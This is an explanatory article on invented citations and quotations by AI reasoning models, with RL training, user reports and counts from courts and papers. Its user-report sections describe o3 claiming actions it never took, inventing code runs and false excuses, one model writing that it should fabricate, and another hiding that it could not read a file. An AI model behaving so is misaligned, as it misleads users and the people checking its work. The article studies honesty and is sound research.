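# Do AI reasoning models lie? Invented citations and quotations, how common they are, and the role of reinforcement learning

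## What counts as an invented source, an error and a lie

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Sometimes they cite books and articles that do not exist, or include quotations that nobody wrote. Users and researchers disagree about whether this is lying, ordinary error or indifference to truth. They also disagree about how common it is, and about whether reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which high-scoring kinds of output become more likely, makes it worse.

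In a hypothetical case, a student writing an essay on Victorian public libraries asks a chatbot for a sentence from a historian to support her claim that libraries kept working men out of pubs. The chatbot returns a polished sentence in quotation marks, with the historian's name, a book title, a year and a page number. The historian and the book are real, but when the student checks the page, she finds a passage about local taxes, and the quoted sentence appears nowhere in the book.

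### Four ways a source can fail

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, and it can look professional. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a volume, page numbers and the name of a real engineering journal that never published it. Other examples have believable authors and the right technical vocabulary. A model may also repeat a fabricated citation that it did not invent. Ansari found that one nonexistent reference had already appeared in an early version of another paper, and suggests that a model picked it up from there.

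Other citations refer to a real work but get its details wrong. Ansari describes a reference to a genuine paper on multistep reasoning that left out two of its authors, added someone who was not one, and gave the wrong conference and year. The error is harder to catch when the citation has a working identifier that leads to a different paper, because a reader who clicks the link and sees a real article may not check whether it is the one cited.

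Researchers distinguish invented sources from citation errors in different ways. *CiteAudit* (2026) treats a reference as a set of five fields (title, authors, web address or other identifier, place of publication, year) and counts it as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all the essential ones. An invented book and a real book with the wrong author therefore both count as hallucinated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) classifies the first as a fabricated reference and the second as a reference with corrupted details. The same set of answers can thus yield quite different rates of "hallucinated citations", depending on the definition.

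Every field of a reference can be correct even though the work does not say what the writer claims. If the chatbot had merely told the student that the historian credits libraries with emptying the pubs, when the historian argued the reverse, someone would have had to read the book to find the error, because a library catalogue would not reveal it. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether references are accurate, but not whether the papers support the passages that cite them. Human authors also make this mistake, which medical researchers confusingly call a "quotation error". *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) uses the term for any reference that does not support the author's claim, with or without quotation marks.

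The student received a fabricated quotation, words presented as verbatim that do not appear in the named source. A quotation can be fabricated even when the book is real and correctly described, and even when the invented sentence would be a fair paraphrase of the book's argument.

One document can contain several of these failures. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, Charlotin applies the labels "Fabricated", "False Quotes" and "Misrepresented" to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers had relied on ChatGPT for legal research.

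### How developers make a thinking model

Much of the dispute concerns reasoning models, also called thinking models, which developers train to write out reasoning before they answer. Commercial developers describe that training only in outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, mentions pretraining on a proprietary mix of data, followed by post-training and fine-tuning that aim to make the model an assistant with certain values. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, much more fully. The institute also released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model from each stage.

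Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. That text includes web pages and academic PDFs, so the model learns what references and quotations look like as well as what particular ones contain. The best prediction for a famous line that recurs thousands of times is its exact wording, but for a sentence on page 143 of an obscure monograph it may only be text that looks like a plausible quotation. Ettinger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 in a shorter stage on selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, and in another on long documents.

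A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. To make it answer them reliably, developers train it on prompts paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3's thinking version was trained on more than two million such examples, with reasoning written by other AI models.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Often a person, or a smaller model that predicts what people like, judges which is better. Ettinger and colleagues instead paired the responses of a capable model with those of a much weaker one and trained Olmo 3 towards the capable model's responses. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL, developers often skip this stage when they are training for reasoning tasks that a program can check.

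RL is the last stage of training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The simplest version of the method then weights each right answer by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25. If all eight answers score the same, the model can't learn anything from them, and Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups.

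What reinforcement learning rewards depends on what the grader can check. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents another open model, lists typical graders: programs that compare mathematical answers with known solutions, run code and reward it only if it passes every test, and check whether a response obeys a stated constraint or exactly matches a reference answer. These programs can't verify a quotation in a history essay unless someone builds a check for it. Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to judge open-ended conversation. If such a judge sees only the answer, it can't compare the student's quotation with the book. It could give an invented quotation the same score as a genuine one, and might score both above an honest report that the model found nothing suitable.

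*What Broke & Why* says that RL reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce ones it never makes. If that is right, RL did not create fabricated quotations from nothing, but it could still make an occasional habit more frequent or suppress it.

### Reasoning, memory and search

A thinking model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. The model may use this text to break up the problem, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers can read all of it, but users of commercial chatbots often see only a summary. When Ettinger and colleagues test Olmo 3, they remove the chain of thought and score only the final answer.

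In the student's case, the chain of thought could be important evidence. If the model noted there that the text of the book was unavailable, and then presented a sentence in its answer as a verbatim quotation from page 143, it would be hard to deny that the model was dishonest. The absence of such a note would prove much less, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its answer.

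The sources available to the model also matter. A chatbot answering from memory has only the numerical settings learned in training, from which it can sometimes reproduce a passage exactly and sometimes only something similar. With a search tool, software fetches pages and gives the model their text to copy from, but the model still composes the answer itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database may still invent or corrupt bibliographic details while processing the results.

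A model may be unable to read an uploaded file because the upload failed or because the file is a scan with no text for the software to extract. One user who had accused models of lying, when asked for an example, shared a transcript that involved quotations from a PDF. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 separates factual hallucinations, which are errors about the world such as a fabricated citation, from situational ones, which are errors about the model's own circumstances. Responding to an attachment that the user never supplied is a situational hallucination, and according to Anthropic the honest reply is to ask for the missing attachment. The distinction is useful because bad memory can explain why a model gets a book's contents wrong, but not why it claims to have just read the book in the present conversation.

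### Hallucination, lie and bullshit

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement by a model, whatever its cause. The term is the broadest and least informative of the three. The student's quotation is a hallucination by any definition, but calling it one doesn't settle whether it was also a lie.

On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. A sincere mistake is therefore not a lie, but a statement that turns out to be true can be one if the speaker believed it was false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, believing this to be false, and the comrade happens to be there. Omissions are not lies on this definition, so a chatbot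 that fails to mention an unreadable file has not lied unless it also states something it believes to be false.

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Under a more modest definition, a statement is a lie if something in the model's workings marks it as false and the model produces it so that readers will believe it.

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. He distinguished it from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the idea applies easily to machines, since any process rewarded for sounding convincing but not for being accurate fits the definition. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) goes further and classes hallucination as a form of bullshit.

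The line between a lie and bullshit is less clear than these definitions suggest. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, holds that every reasonable definition of lying requires the speaker to say something they believe is false or don't believe is true. Someone who makes a claim with no view on whether it is true meets that requirement, though a lie has other requirements too. Two readers may agree on all the facts about the model and still disagree about whether to call the student's quotation a lie or bullshit.

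Still, the three accounts lead to different predictions. If the quotation was an honest error, the model reconstructed the sentence as best it could and nothing inside it flagged the result. It should then tend to get famous lines right and obscure ones wrong, and giving it the full text of the book should prevent most of the errors. If the quotation was a lie, there should be some internal sign that the sentence did not come from the book, perhaps similar to the one that appears when a user asks for a made-up sentence in the historian's style. If it was bullshit, the model produced the sentence without regard to whether it was genuine. It would sound equally sure of real and invented quotations, and might not use a search tool even when a search would have settled the matter.

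Some evidence that looks telling does not help distinguish between the accounts. The quotation suited the student's argument suspiciously well, but she had asked for a supporting sentence, and a faulty memory steered by that request would also tend to produce one. An apology from the chatbot when she complains does not help much either. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) doubts that chatbots make genuine assertions, and notes that an apology can be sincere or insincere but cannot be accurate or inaccurate. Frankfurt's term, taken strictly, does not apply to an apology.

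### What the dispute turns on

How often this happens depends on which failures one counts and on the unit, since the share of citations that are invented differs from the share of responses with at least one falsehood. The strongest claim in circulation, that current models lie in most of their responses, needs evidence about how the models work as well as a count of false statements.

A lie differs from an error in that the model represents what it writes as false, which a user can rarely determine from the answer alone. Whether RL is the cause is a separate question, because RL could increase fabrication in a model that doesn't represent its quotations as false, and a model that does could have learned to supply them some other way. Comparing one model before and after RL is the natural way to test its effect. Ettinger and colleagues released intermediate versions of Olmo 3 that make this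 comparison possible, but outsiders usually can't run it on commercial models.

If the rate of invented quotations falls, models may be remembering more, searching more, or more often declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. The drop might also reflect what developers have chosen to check. A grader that looks up whether each cited book exists could nearly eliminate fabricated citations, but models could still attribute invented quotations to real books.

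## User reports of invented quotations and attempts to repeat them

In November 2025, AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso published *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay arguing that language models were in practice learning to do what their developers intend. As part of his evidence, he wrote that prompting alone would rarely make a model dishonest, and that anyone who wanted a dishonest model would have to retrain it. "My models lie to me every day," a baffled reader replied in the discussion under the essay. He wrote that they made up quotations they knew were not real and pretended that search results supported what they had already told him.

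The critic checks a model's claims by asking it for supporting quotations or excerpts from articles. By his account, it then behaves like a teenager with little integrity, making something up to justify its earlier statement and, when caught, agreeing that it was wrong and making up something else to support the opposite. He reported much worse results when the conversation had opened with a broad question and the model had already taken a position than when he asked for sources from the beginning.

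Garriga-Alonso answered that he did not have this experience at all. He found models' answers broadly correct, and the occasional invented citation looked to him like incompetence. He thought a follow-up prompt telling the model to go through all its citations would remove nearly all the invented ones. He asked for an example.

### The scanned magazine article

The critic posted a link to a ChatGPT conversation in which he had tried to get quotations from a long PDF. It was a scan of "Vietnam Cover-up: Playing War with Numbers", which Sam Adams, a former CIA analyst, published in *Harper's* magazine in May 1975. According to Moïse's annotated bibliography of the Vietnam War, Adams accused US intelligence of deliberately underestimating enemy strength to keep up optimism about the war.

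According to the critic, basically all the quotations from the PDF in that conversation were made up. He said that when he told ChatGPT to give him actual quotations, it invented more, which looked exactly like what he wanted. He conceded that the transcript alone does not make this fully apparent. A reader cannot tell from it which of the quoted sentences Adams wrote, so the claim that they were false rests on the critic's word. He also said that he had used a thinking model, as he nearly always does, and that as far as he knew he had no custom instructions that could have affected the result.

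### Repeating the request

Garriga-Alonso downloaded the same PDF and pasted the critic's prompt into ChatGPT, losing the spaces between the words. The free version immediately answered that it could not read the file because the scan had not gone through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into text. At least one version of ChatGPT could therefore detect and report the problem, but this is weak evidence about the critic's conversation, since he had used a thinking model on a paid account.

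On his own paid account Garriga-Alonso got a good deal of reasoning and one very short quotation: "There goes the whole damn order of battle!" That sentence is genuine. A declassified government file that begins with Stearman's memorandum *U. S. Participation in the "Fishhook" Operation* (1975) also contains a copy of Adams's article. In it, Adams recalls finding in August 1966 that the official count of guerrillas in one province was about an eighth of the Vietcong's own figure, and almost shouting those words from his desk. (An order of battle is an estimate of the enemy's forces.)

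Garriga-Alonso then repeated the critic's follow-up, asking for a longer quotation, or two or three. ChatGPT answered that it could not read the PDF. He concluded that it had produced the first quotation from memory, which he called impressive but wrong. The first quotation was accurate, so without the follow-up he would have been mistaken about where it came from.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, asked whether the others had used ChatGPT's faster "instant" model. He admitted he was biased, but said he did not come across hallucinations in his daily use of the company's GPT-5 thinking models. The critic replied that he had used the thinking model. Garriga-Alonso had left ChatGPT on its default "Auto" setting, so he selected GPT-5.1 Thinking and tried again.

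This attempt was the most informative because he could open the chain of thought. The model gave the same short quotation, again with no warning about the file. Its reasoning showed that it had found the words by searching the web for the article, which corrected his guess about memory. When he insisted on something longer, the model tried to run OCR on the scan, failed, and looked for a text version elsewhere. It had a snippet of about 200 words from the CIA's online copy but could not fetch the rest because of a redirect loop. Its reasoning mentioned *Harper's* and other sites as possible sources of the full article. It was also trying to follow a rule that limited it to quoting 25 words from any one source, which Garriga-Alonso thought crazy for a document he had uploaded himself. It eventually gave him one more short quotation. Both quotations were in Adams's article, but the model had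 not taken either from the PDF.

The critic had bet that the chain of thought in his own case, if anyone could see it, would show the model realising that it could not read the file, trying some alternatives and eventually just writing the invented quotations. Most of that sequence occurred in Garriga-Alonso's test. The model noted in its reasoning that it could not read the file but left this out of its answer, so the user never learned of the problem. But it did not invent anything, and kept searching until it found real words to quote. Garriga-Alonso thought it should have told him about the file, which he could have fixed, and then carried on searching as it did.

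### Fluent quotations that nobody checked

Barak agreed that the model should have warned the user, and said he would repeat the test and pass feedback on inside OpenAI. The critic doubted that this would help because he expected the company to patch one kind of instance and so hide a general tendency. Barak replied that the two issues were separate. He could report a possible defect in how ChatGPT handles scanned PDFs to people able to fix it, but he described getting models to report with complete honesty what they did and did not do as longer-term work that patches would not accomplish.

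Barak tried the same file and prompt himself. GPT-5.1 Thinking gave him a line that an American general supposedly said to Adams at a 1967 conference on enemy strength, that the basic problem was an order "to keep our numbers under 300,000". It recommended placing the line after a particular paragraph of the critic's draft. Barak also put the PDF in a folder and gave the task to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can work with files on a user's computer. Codex returned a passage of nearly sixty words with an approximate page reference. In the passage, Adams reports 200,000 more enemy troops than the official figures, gets no reply, and finds his memo in a safe, in a folder marked "Indefinite Hold".

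Barak wrote that he had been too lazy to check either quotation. The critic, who had no OCR tool to hand, replied that the quotations seemed plausibly real to him, which was part of the problem. Another participant pointed out that Chrome on a Mac automatically recognises the text in a scan, so an ordinary word search would have been enough to check them.

The Codex passage closely matches the copy of the article in the file with Stearman's memorandum. The first two words are garbled in the machine-read text, but the rest is there. The ellipses are slightly misleading, because a reader would assume that Adams had written only one memo. He had written two by that point. The first came back to him without comment, and he found the second in the safe. Codex cited a file whose name ends in "ocr", which suggests that it was working from machine-read text. If so, it had a text to copy from, which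 the models in the other attempts did not.

The general's remark is harder to assess. It concerns a later part of Adams's story and fits the article's subject perfectly. Both a genuine quotation and a good invention would fit that well, so the critic's impression that it seemed real does not show which it is.

None of these repetitions produced a quotation that anyone showed to be false. One produced a refusal, three produced real words from the article, and Barak's attempt with ChatGPT is unresolved. The critic accepted that the system might not always fabricate, but maintained that it clearly had on that occasion and that it generally did when he used it. So few attempts cannot refute him. If each had a one-in-five chance of producing an invention, four clean results in a row would still occur about 41 percent of the time. If the chance were one in two, they would occur about 6 percent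 of the time. This calculation also generously treats the free version, the Auto setting, GPT-5.1 Thinking and Codex as one system. The repetitions are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT almost always made up quotations from this PDF, but it could still have done so often enough to matter. None of them recreated the situation that the critic thought worst, in which the user asks for evidence after the model has taken a position.

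### Phone calls and private chats

Seven months earlier, users had begun reporting more outlandish inventions from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects some of their posts. When a user known as Davidad was looking for somewhere to get oatmeal, o3 worked for eight seconds and told him that it had placed several phone calls to confirm details about a Blue Bottle café. When Nathan Labenz used the model to plan travel, it invented charming details about Airbnb hosts.

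Albert Didriksen, an alternate for a Fulbright scholarship, asked o3 about his chances of moving up to a funded place. According to o3, about a third of alternates do. When he asked for its sources, they included private chats and in-person question-and-answer sessions. o3 could not have had this evidence, though the figure could still be right.

Cases like these are easier to judge than the Adams quotations, because it is clear without checking an archive that a chatbot did not ring a café several times in eight seconds. Anthropic calls errors about the model's own circumstances situational. Mowshowitz argued that lies this implausible at least alert people to the problem, and he worried more about training that might teach models to hide such behaviour better.

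In one post in the collection, a user who had given o3 a hard puzzle reported that o3 had written in its reasoning that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy him, and that it then did. If his description is accurate, the model wrote down that its answer was invented before presenting it as a solution. None of the repetitions with the Adams PDF came close to showing this. Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company was working on the problem.

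Most people who made these reports didn't say how much they had used the model without incident. Wildeford, however, counted three clear inventions in about ten hours of using o3, in *Weekend Links #12*. One was a claim, in an email o3 drafted for him, that he had done something he had neither done nor talked about doing. He kept using o3 as his default because he thought it was the most intelligent model available, but he preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 for work that needed high reliability. He also found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 blatantly invented things much less often than o3.

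### Transluce's tests of o3

Transluce, a company that evaluates AI systems, had found the same behaviour before o3's release, when OpenAI gave it early access to the model. Transluce tested o3's truthfulness with human testers and automated agents, which are programs that converse with the model in place of a person. According to Wildeford's summary of the study, o3 frequently made up actions it claimed to have taken, then gave elaborate justifications when challenged.

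Many of the invented actions involved running computer code. In one conversation, o3 wrote that it had timed some Python code on a particular 2021 MacBook Pro, but no such laptop existed. In another, it wrote that it had run a Python script on its own machine to analyse a web server's logs. After the tester pressed for details, it eventually wrote that it had no Python interpreter, the program needed to run the script, and that the output was "handcrafted".

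In the longest of these exchanges, the tester asked o3 for a random prime number, and it gave a number divisible by 3. Asked how this had happened, o3 described a procedure it claimed to have followed, with fake terminal output and performance figures. When the tester confronted it more directly, o3 replied that it had originally generated a prime number but had pasted a different one into the chat by mistake and since lost the original. It never acknowledged that it had not run any code.

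Unlike the posts Mowshowitz gathered, these conversations came from people who were deliberately testing the model, before users' complaints could have told them what to look for. The stories about phone calls and private chats are therefore unlikely to be jokes or misunderstandings. The study is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Transluce's testers were probing for untruthfulness and kept asking questions after a suspicious answer. Ordinary users may encounter it at a different rate. The examples also don't involve quotations. They show o3 inventing a process, and a model could do that often but quote books accurately, or do it rarely but misquote books often.

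### What happened when users objected

In several of these accounts, users who objected to an invention often got another one. The critic asked for real quotations from his PDF and reported getting more false ones. Another participant in the same discussion described a model that invented a DOI, the permanent identifier that is supposed to lead to a published article, and then invented another. He said this was very common in his experience. A reader can test a DOI in a browser within seconds, which may be why users catch these inventions when they might miss a false quotation.

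A reader of Mowshowitz's article reported spending about ninety minutes following o3's instructions for a routine task that turned out to be impossible. The instructions referred to menu items and documentation that did not exist. Whenever the user could not find something, o3 apologised, said it had been thinking of an outdated version and described what it claimed was the real procedure.

In other cases, the model admitted the truth when questioned. Labenz reported that o3 did so about the Airbnb hosts, and ChatGPT told Garriga-Alonso that it could not read his PDF as soon as he asked for a longer quotation. Transluce's tester got an admission about the web-server logs, but only after some persistence.

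A model's later admission or excuse is poor evidence of what went on when it wrote the original answer, including whether it knew the answer was false. Wildeford points out that OpenAI designed o3 to discard its reasoning after each answer, so when a user asked it to explain one, it could see what it had written but not why. It would then have written its false explanation of the prime number from scratch, with no more access to the original reasoning than the tester had.

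### What self-selected reports can show

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a behavior occurs. The invented phone calls and the nonexistent laptop prove that o3 could describe actions it had never taken. Researchers can also use such reports to decide which requests to test. Without the critic's complaint, few people would have thought to try a scanned magazine article with no readable text.

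Collections of user reports cannot show how common fabrication is, because people post what startles them. Suppose that users ask chatbots for a quotation ten million times a day and that one answer in ten thousand is a brazen fabrication. That makes a thousand a day, enough to fill many articles, even if the chatbots get the other 99.99 percent right. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing*, a later article based on a talk, is one such collection of true stories about frontier models making things up, most of them from the month or two before the talk. It is good evidence that the problem continued after o3, but it does not show whether fabrication had become rarer. Collections also overlap. The three inventions Wildeford reported appear in both his newsletter and Mowshowitz's article, so a reader who added up the two would count them twice.

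Selection can also hide fabrications, because people don't report false quotations they fail to notice. Barak believed that he did not encounter hallucinations, but he posted two quotations without checking them. Mowshowitz wrote that o3 lied to others but did not seem to lie to him. He considered the possibility that he hadn't noticed, but mainly credited his custom instructions and way of prompting. Right after he published the article, o3 made things up in answer to his question about summer camps.

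People also ask models for different things. One participant in the discussion under Garriga-Alonso's essay, who did not feel lied to, said he tries to ask questions that models can probably answer truthfully. Another wondered whether those who complained were mostly using models as coding agents, which may behave differently from chatbots. The critic was asking for verbatim quotations to support claims the model had already made, which may be among the hardest requests. He could therefore see fabrications every day while Garriga-Alonso saw almost none, and both reports could be accurate.

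To measure how often a model invents quotations in response to requests like the critic's, a tester would have to choose the documents and prompts before seeing any answers, run each prompt many times on a named model, and check every quotation against the source, including those that look correct.

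## Invented sources in courts, research and the press

Public documents provide stronger evidence of invented sources than complaints about private chats do. A legal brief, journal article or news story stays on record, so an opponent, an editor or the person supposedly quoted can check its sources. But at least one person has usually handled the text before it becomes public, and the document rarely shows which model produced it or what the user asked for.

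### A prosecutor's missing case

In October 2026, the High Court in England heard a challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) decision to continue prosecuting a boy for a rape he allegedly committed at the age of 11. He is identified as LYC in *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026). *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that a senior prosecutor's written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. Both sides later agreed that no such case exists. The prosecutor said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles she had drawn from *R v J* did not appear in *R v JTB*.

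The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the issue was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law, and the judges had already rejected the criticisms of them. They did not explain how the citation had got into the record. The prosecutor may have half-remembered the name of the real case, though that would not explain why the date was off by fifteen years. Alternatively, a language model may have invented the citation.

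AI is suspected in *R v J* partly because the CPS had already admitted in July that it put cases invented by AI before the High Court in an extradition appeal. The CPS itself identified the cause in that appeal, which makes it clear evidence about language models in a way that *R v J* is not.

### A correction that kept a fictitious case

A lawyer for a woman suing Nevada brothels admitted using AI in the case. He was working with attorneys from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group. Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to NCOSE, reproduces much of Judge Andrew Gordon's order on what followed.

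After Gordon ruled against their client, the lawyers asked him to reconsider. A defendant called Bistro pointed out that their motion contained quotations that did not exist as cited, cases that did not support the points made, and sources that did not exist. The lawyers left the motion in place, dismissed the complaints as quibbling and filed a reply that also contained misquotations. Bistro flagged those too, and about a month later the lawyers filed corrected versions.

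The corrected motion still cited *Cross*, which does not exist, and *Marcum*, which does not address the point at issue. The passages Techdirt quotes from the order describe both as citations the lawyers had failed to remove, although its headline gives the impression that the correction introduced more fake cases.

The lawyers had cited both cases to show that, under Nevada law, a contract made under threat is void from the start, not just open to cancellation. Their client's new local lawyer later admitted that he could find no existing Nevada law to support this, so deleting the two citations would have left that part of the argument unsupported.

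Gordon treated the errors as AI hallucinations, but people left them in the case even after an opponent's objections and a supposed correction. He found that the six NCOSE attorneys working on the case shared responsibility for checking the citations. He struck the filings and ordered NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* responded to doubts about their citations by submitting what they presented as copies of the missing opinions, according to Charlotin's entry on the case. ChatGPT had written those as well, and they contained more bogus citations. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, but that finding does not show whether ChatGPT represented its own text as false.

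### How many court cases there are

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began his database in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list of a hundred cases, some confirmed and others only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

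The total keeps growing, but new cases may be arriving more slowly. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, which had more than five weeks left. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the slowdown. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the apparent decline may come from delays in adding cases to the database. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases there on 12 October. The total rose by 150 in the six weeks before Robert's article, more than her figure for the fourth quarter so far. Charlotin was probably still adding decisions from earlier months, and the counts for the latest quarters will rise once he has found the rest. Robert also links to an article in *Texas Lawyer* whose headline suggests that subtler errors may be replacing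 fake citations.

Vaquill downloaded the database and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves account for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, and only a warning in some of the others.

The database is little help in comparing models. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), people who submitted hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. But Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Of the 117 that name one, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude. ChatGPT may invent more cases, or more lawyers may use it. About 30 to 40 entries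 name products sold to lawyers, so using a specialist tool does not remove the need to check citations. Even an entry that lists "ChatGPT" may not show whether the lawyer used a reasoning model.

### Nonexistent references in research papers

Scientific papers allow a more systematic count, because each one lists its references and large databases record most existing works. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

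The researchers looked only for titles that do not exist. They extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1 percent of references. They then used a language model to help set aside items that were not academic works, such as web pages, and clean up badly extracted titles. After a second search, 1.54 percent remained unmatched. They searched for these in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

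Some of the remaining unmatched references were real, because human authors garble titles and cite works that no database includes, and software misreads reference lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references that went unmatched before language models were in wide use, which stayed fairly stable until late 2022, and counted only the excess over that level. If 1.0 percent of references had failed to match in earlier years and 1.4 percent failed now, for example, they would attribute only the extra 0.4 points to hallucination. They did not label any individual reference as invented by AI.

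By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

| Collection | References checked | Excess unmatched references | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 260 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 480 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 50 |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 370 |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest this was because chatbots had by then gained search tools and research assistants that generate citations automatically, but they did not test this explanation. They project that the four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated citations from 2025 alone. They had to extrapolate because their data ended in August and they had examined only a tenth of the PubMed Central papers, which contribute most of the total.

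The subtraction depends on ordinary errors staying at their old level. If researchers had also begun citing more obscure works, or if more of them had made up references themselves, the excess would include those references too. But fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers show the same pattern. Together with the excess, these patterns are good evidence that language models account for much of the rise, though they don't show where any particular reference came from.

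Other features of the method probably make the estimate too low. It counts a reference as a match if the title is real, even if the listed authors are wrong or the paper does not support the claim. An invented title may also pass the Google Scholar test if several authors have copied it from one another. The researchers found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists.

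The false references are spread thinly across many papers. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a mostly sound list from a model without checking every entry, and that a few wholly fake papers do not explain the increase. The share of papers with at least one false reference is therefore much higher than the share of references that are false.

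Less experienced authors were more likely to include invented references. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained them had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones.

Reviewers also missed most of the invented references. Nonexistent references were 4.5 times as common in submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of nonexistent references still got past the moderators. They tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, and found that 85 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

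### Invented experts and a consultancy's report

News stories contain fewer formal references, but the people quoted in them can object to false quotations. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, named five nonexistent EFF experts who had appeared over the previous two months in articles on News-USA Today, a site with no connection to the newspaper *USA Today*. EFF had complained of a wave of phony quotations the year before.

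Readers could not catch these quotations by looking up the source, because there is none, but EFF could catch them easily because it knows who works there. Richman blames AI, which media companies use as a cheap substitute for journalists, but he also allows that such sites may be "hallucinating or fabricating". The quotations are false, but the articles don't prove that a model invented them, since a person could have made up the experts.

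Consultancies have the same problem. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) described many hallucinations in a report on AI by KPMG, one of the largest firms. The article also carried a warning from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, that citation hallucinations were rising. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues list two other searches in which GPTZero reported more than 50 hallucinations in papers for one leading AI conference and 100 in papers accepted by another.

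### What the records measure

A false reference reaches the public record only if a model invents it and everyone who handles the document fails to remove it. For research papers, this gives a simple relation:

share of references recorded as false = share that came from a model × share of those that it invented × share of the inventions that nobody removed

Models that invent references at very different rates could leave the same share of false references in papers. Suppose models supplied 10 percent of all references and invented 20 percent of those, and authors missed 20 percent of the inventions. False references would then make up 0.4 percent of the total, close to the figure for arXiv. The share would also be 0.4 percent if models supplied 40 percent of references and invented 2 percent of those, and authors missed half of the inventions. Yet the models in the first case invent ten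 times as large a share of the references they supply. Measuring a model's own rate of invention therefore requires controlled tests of named models.

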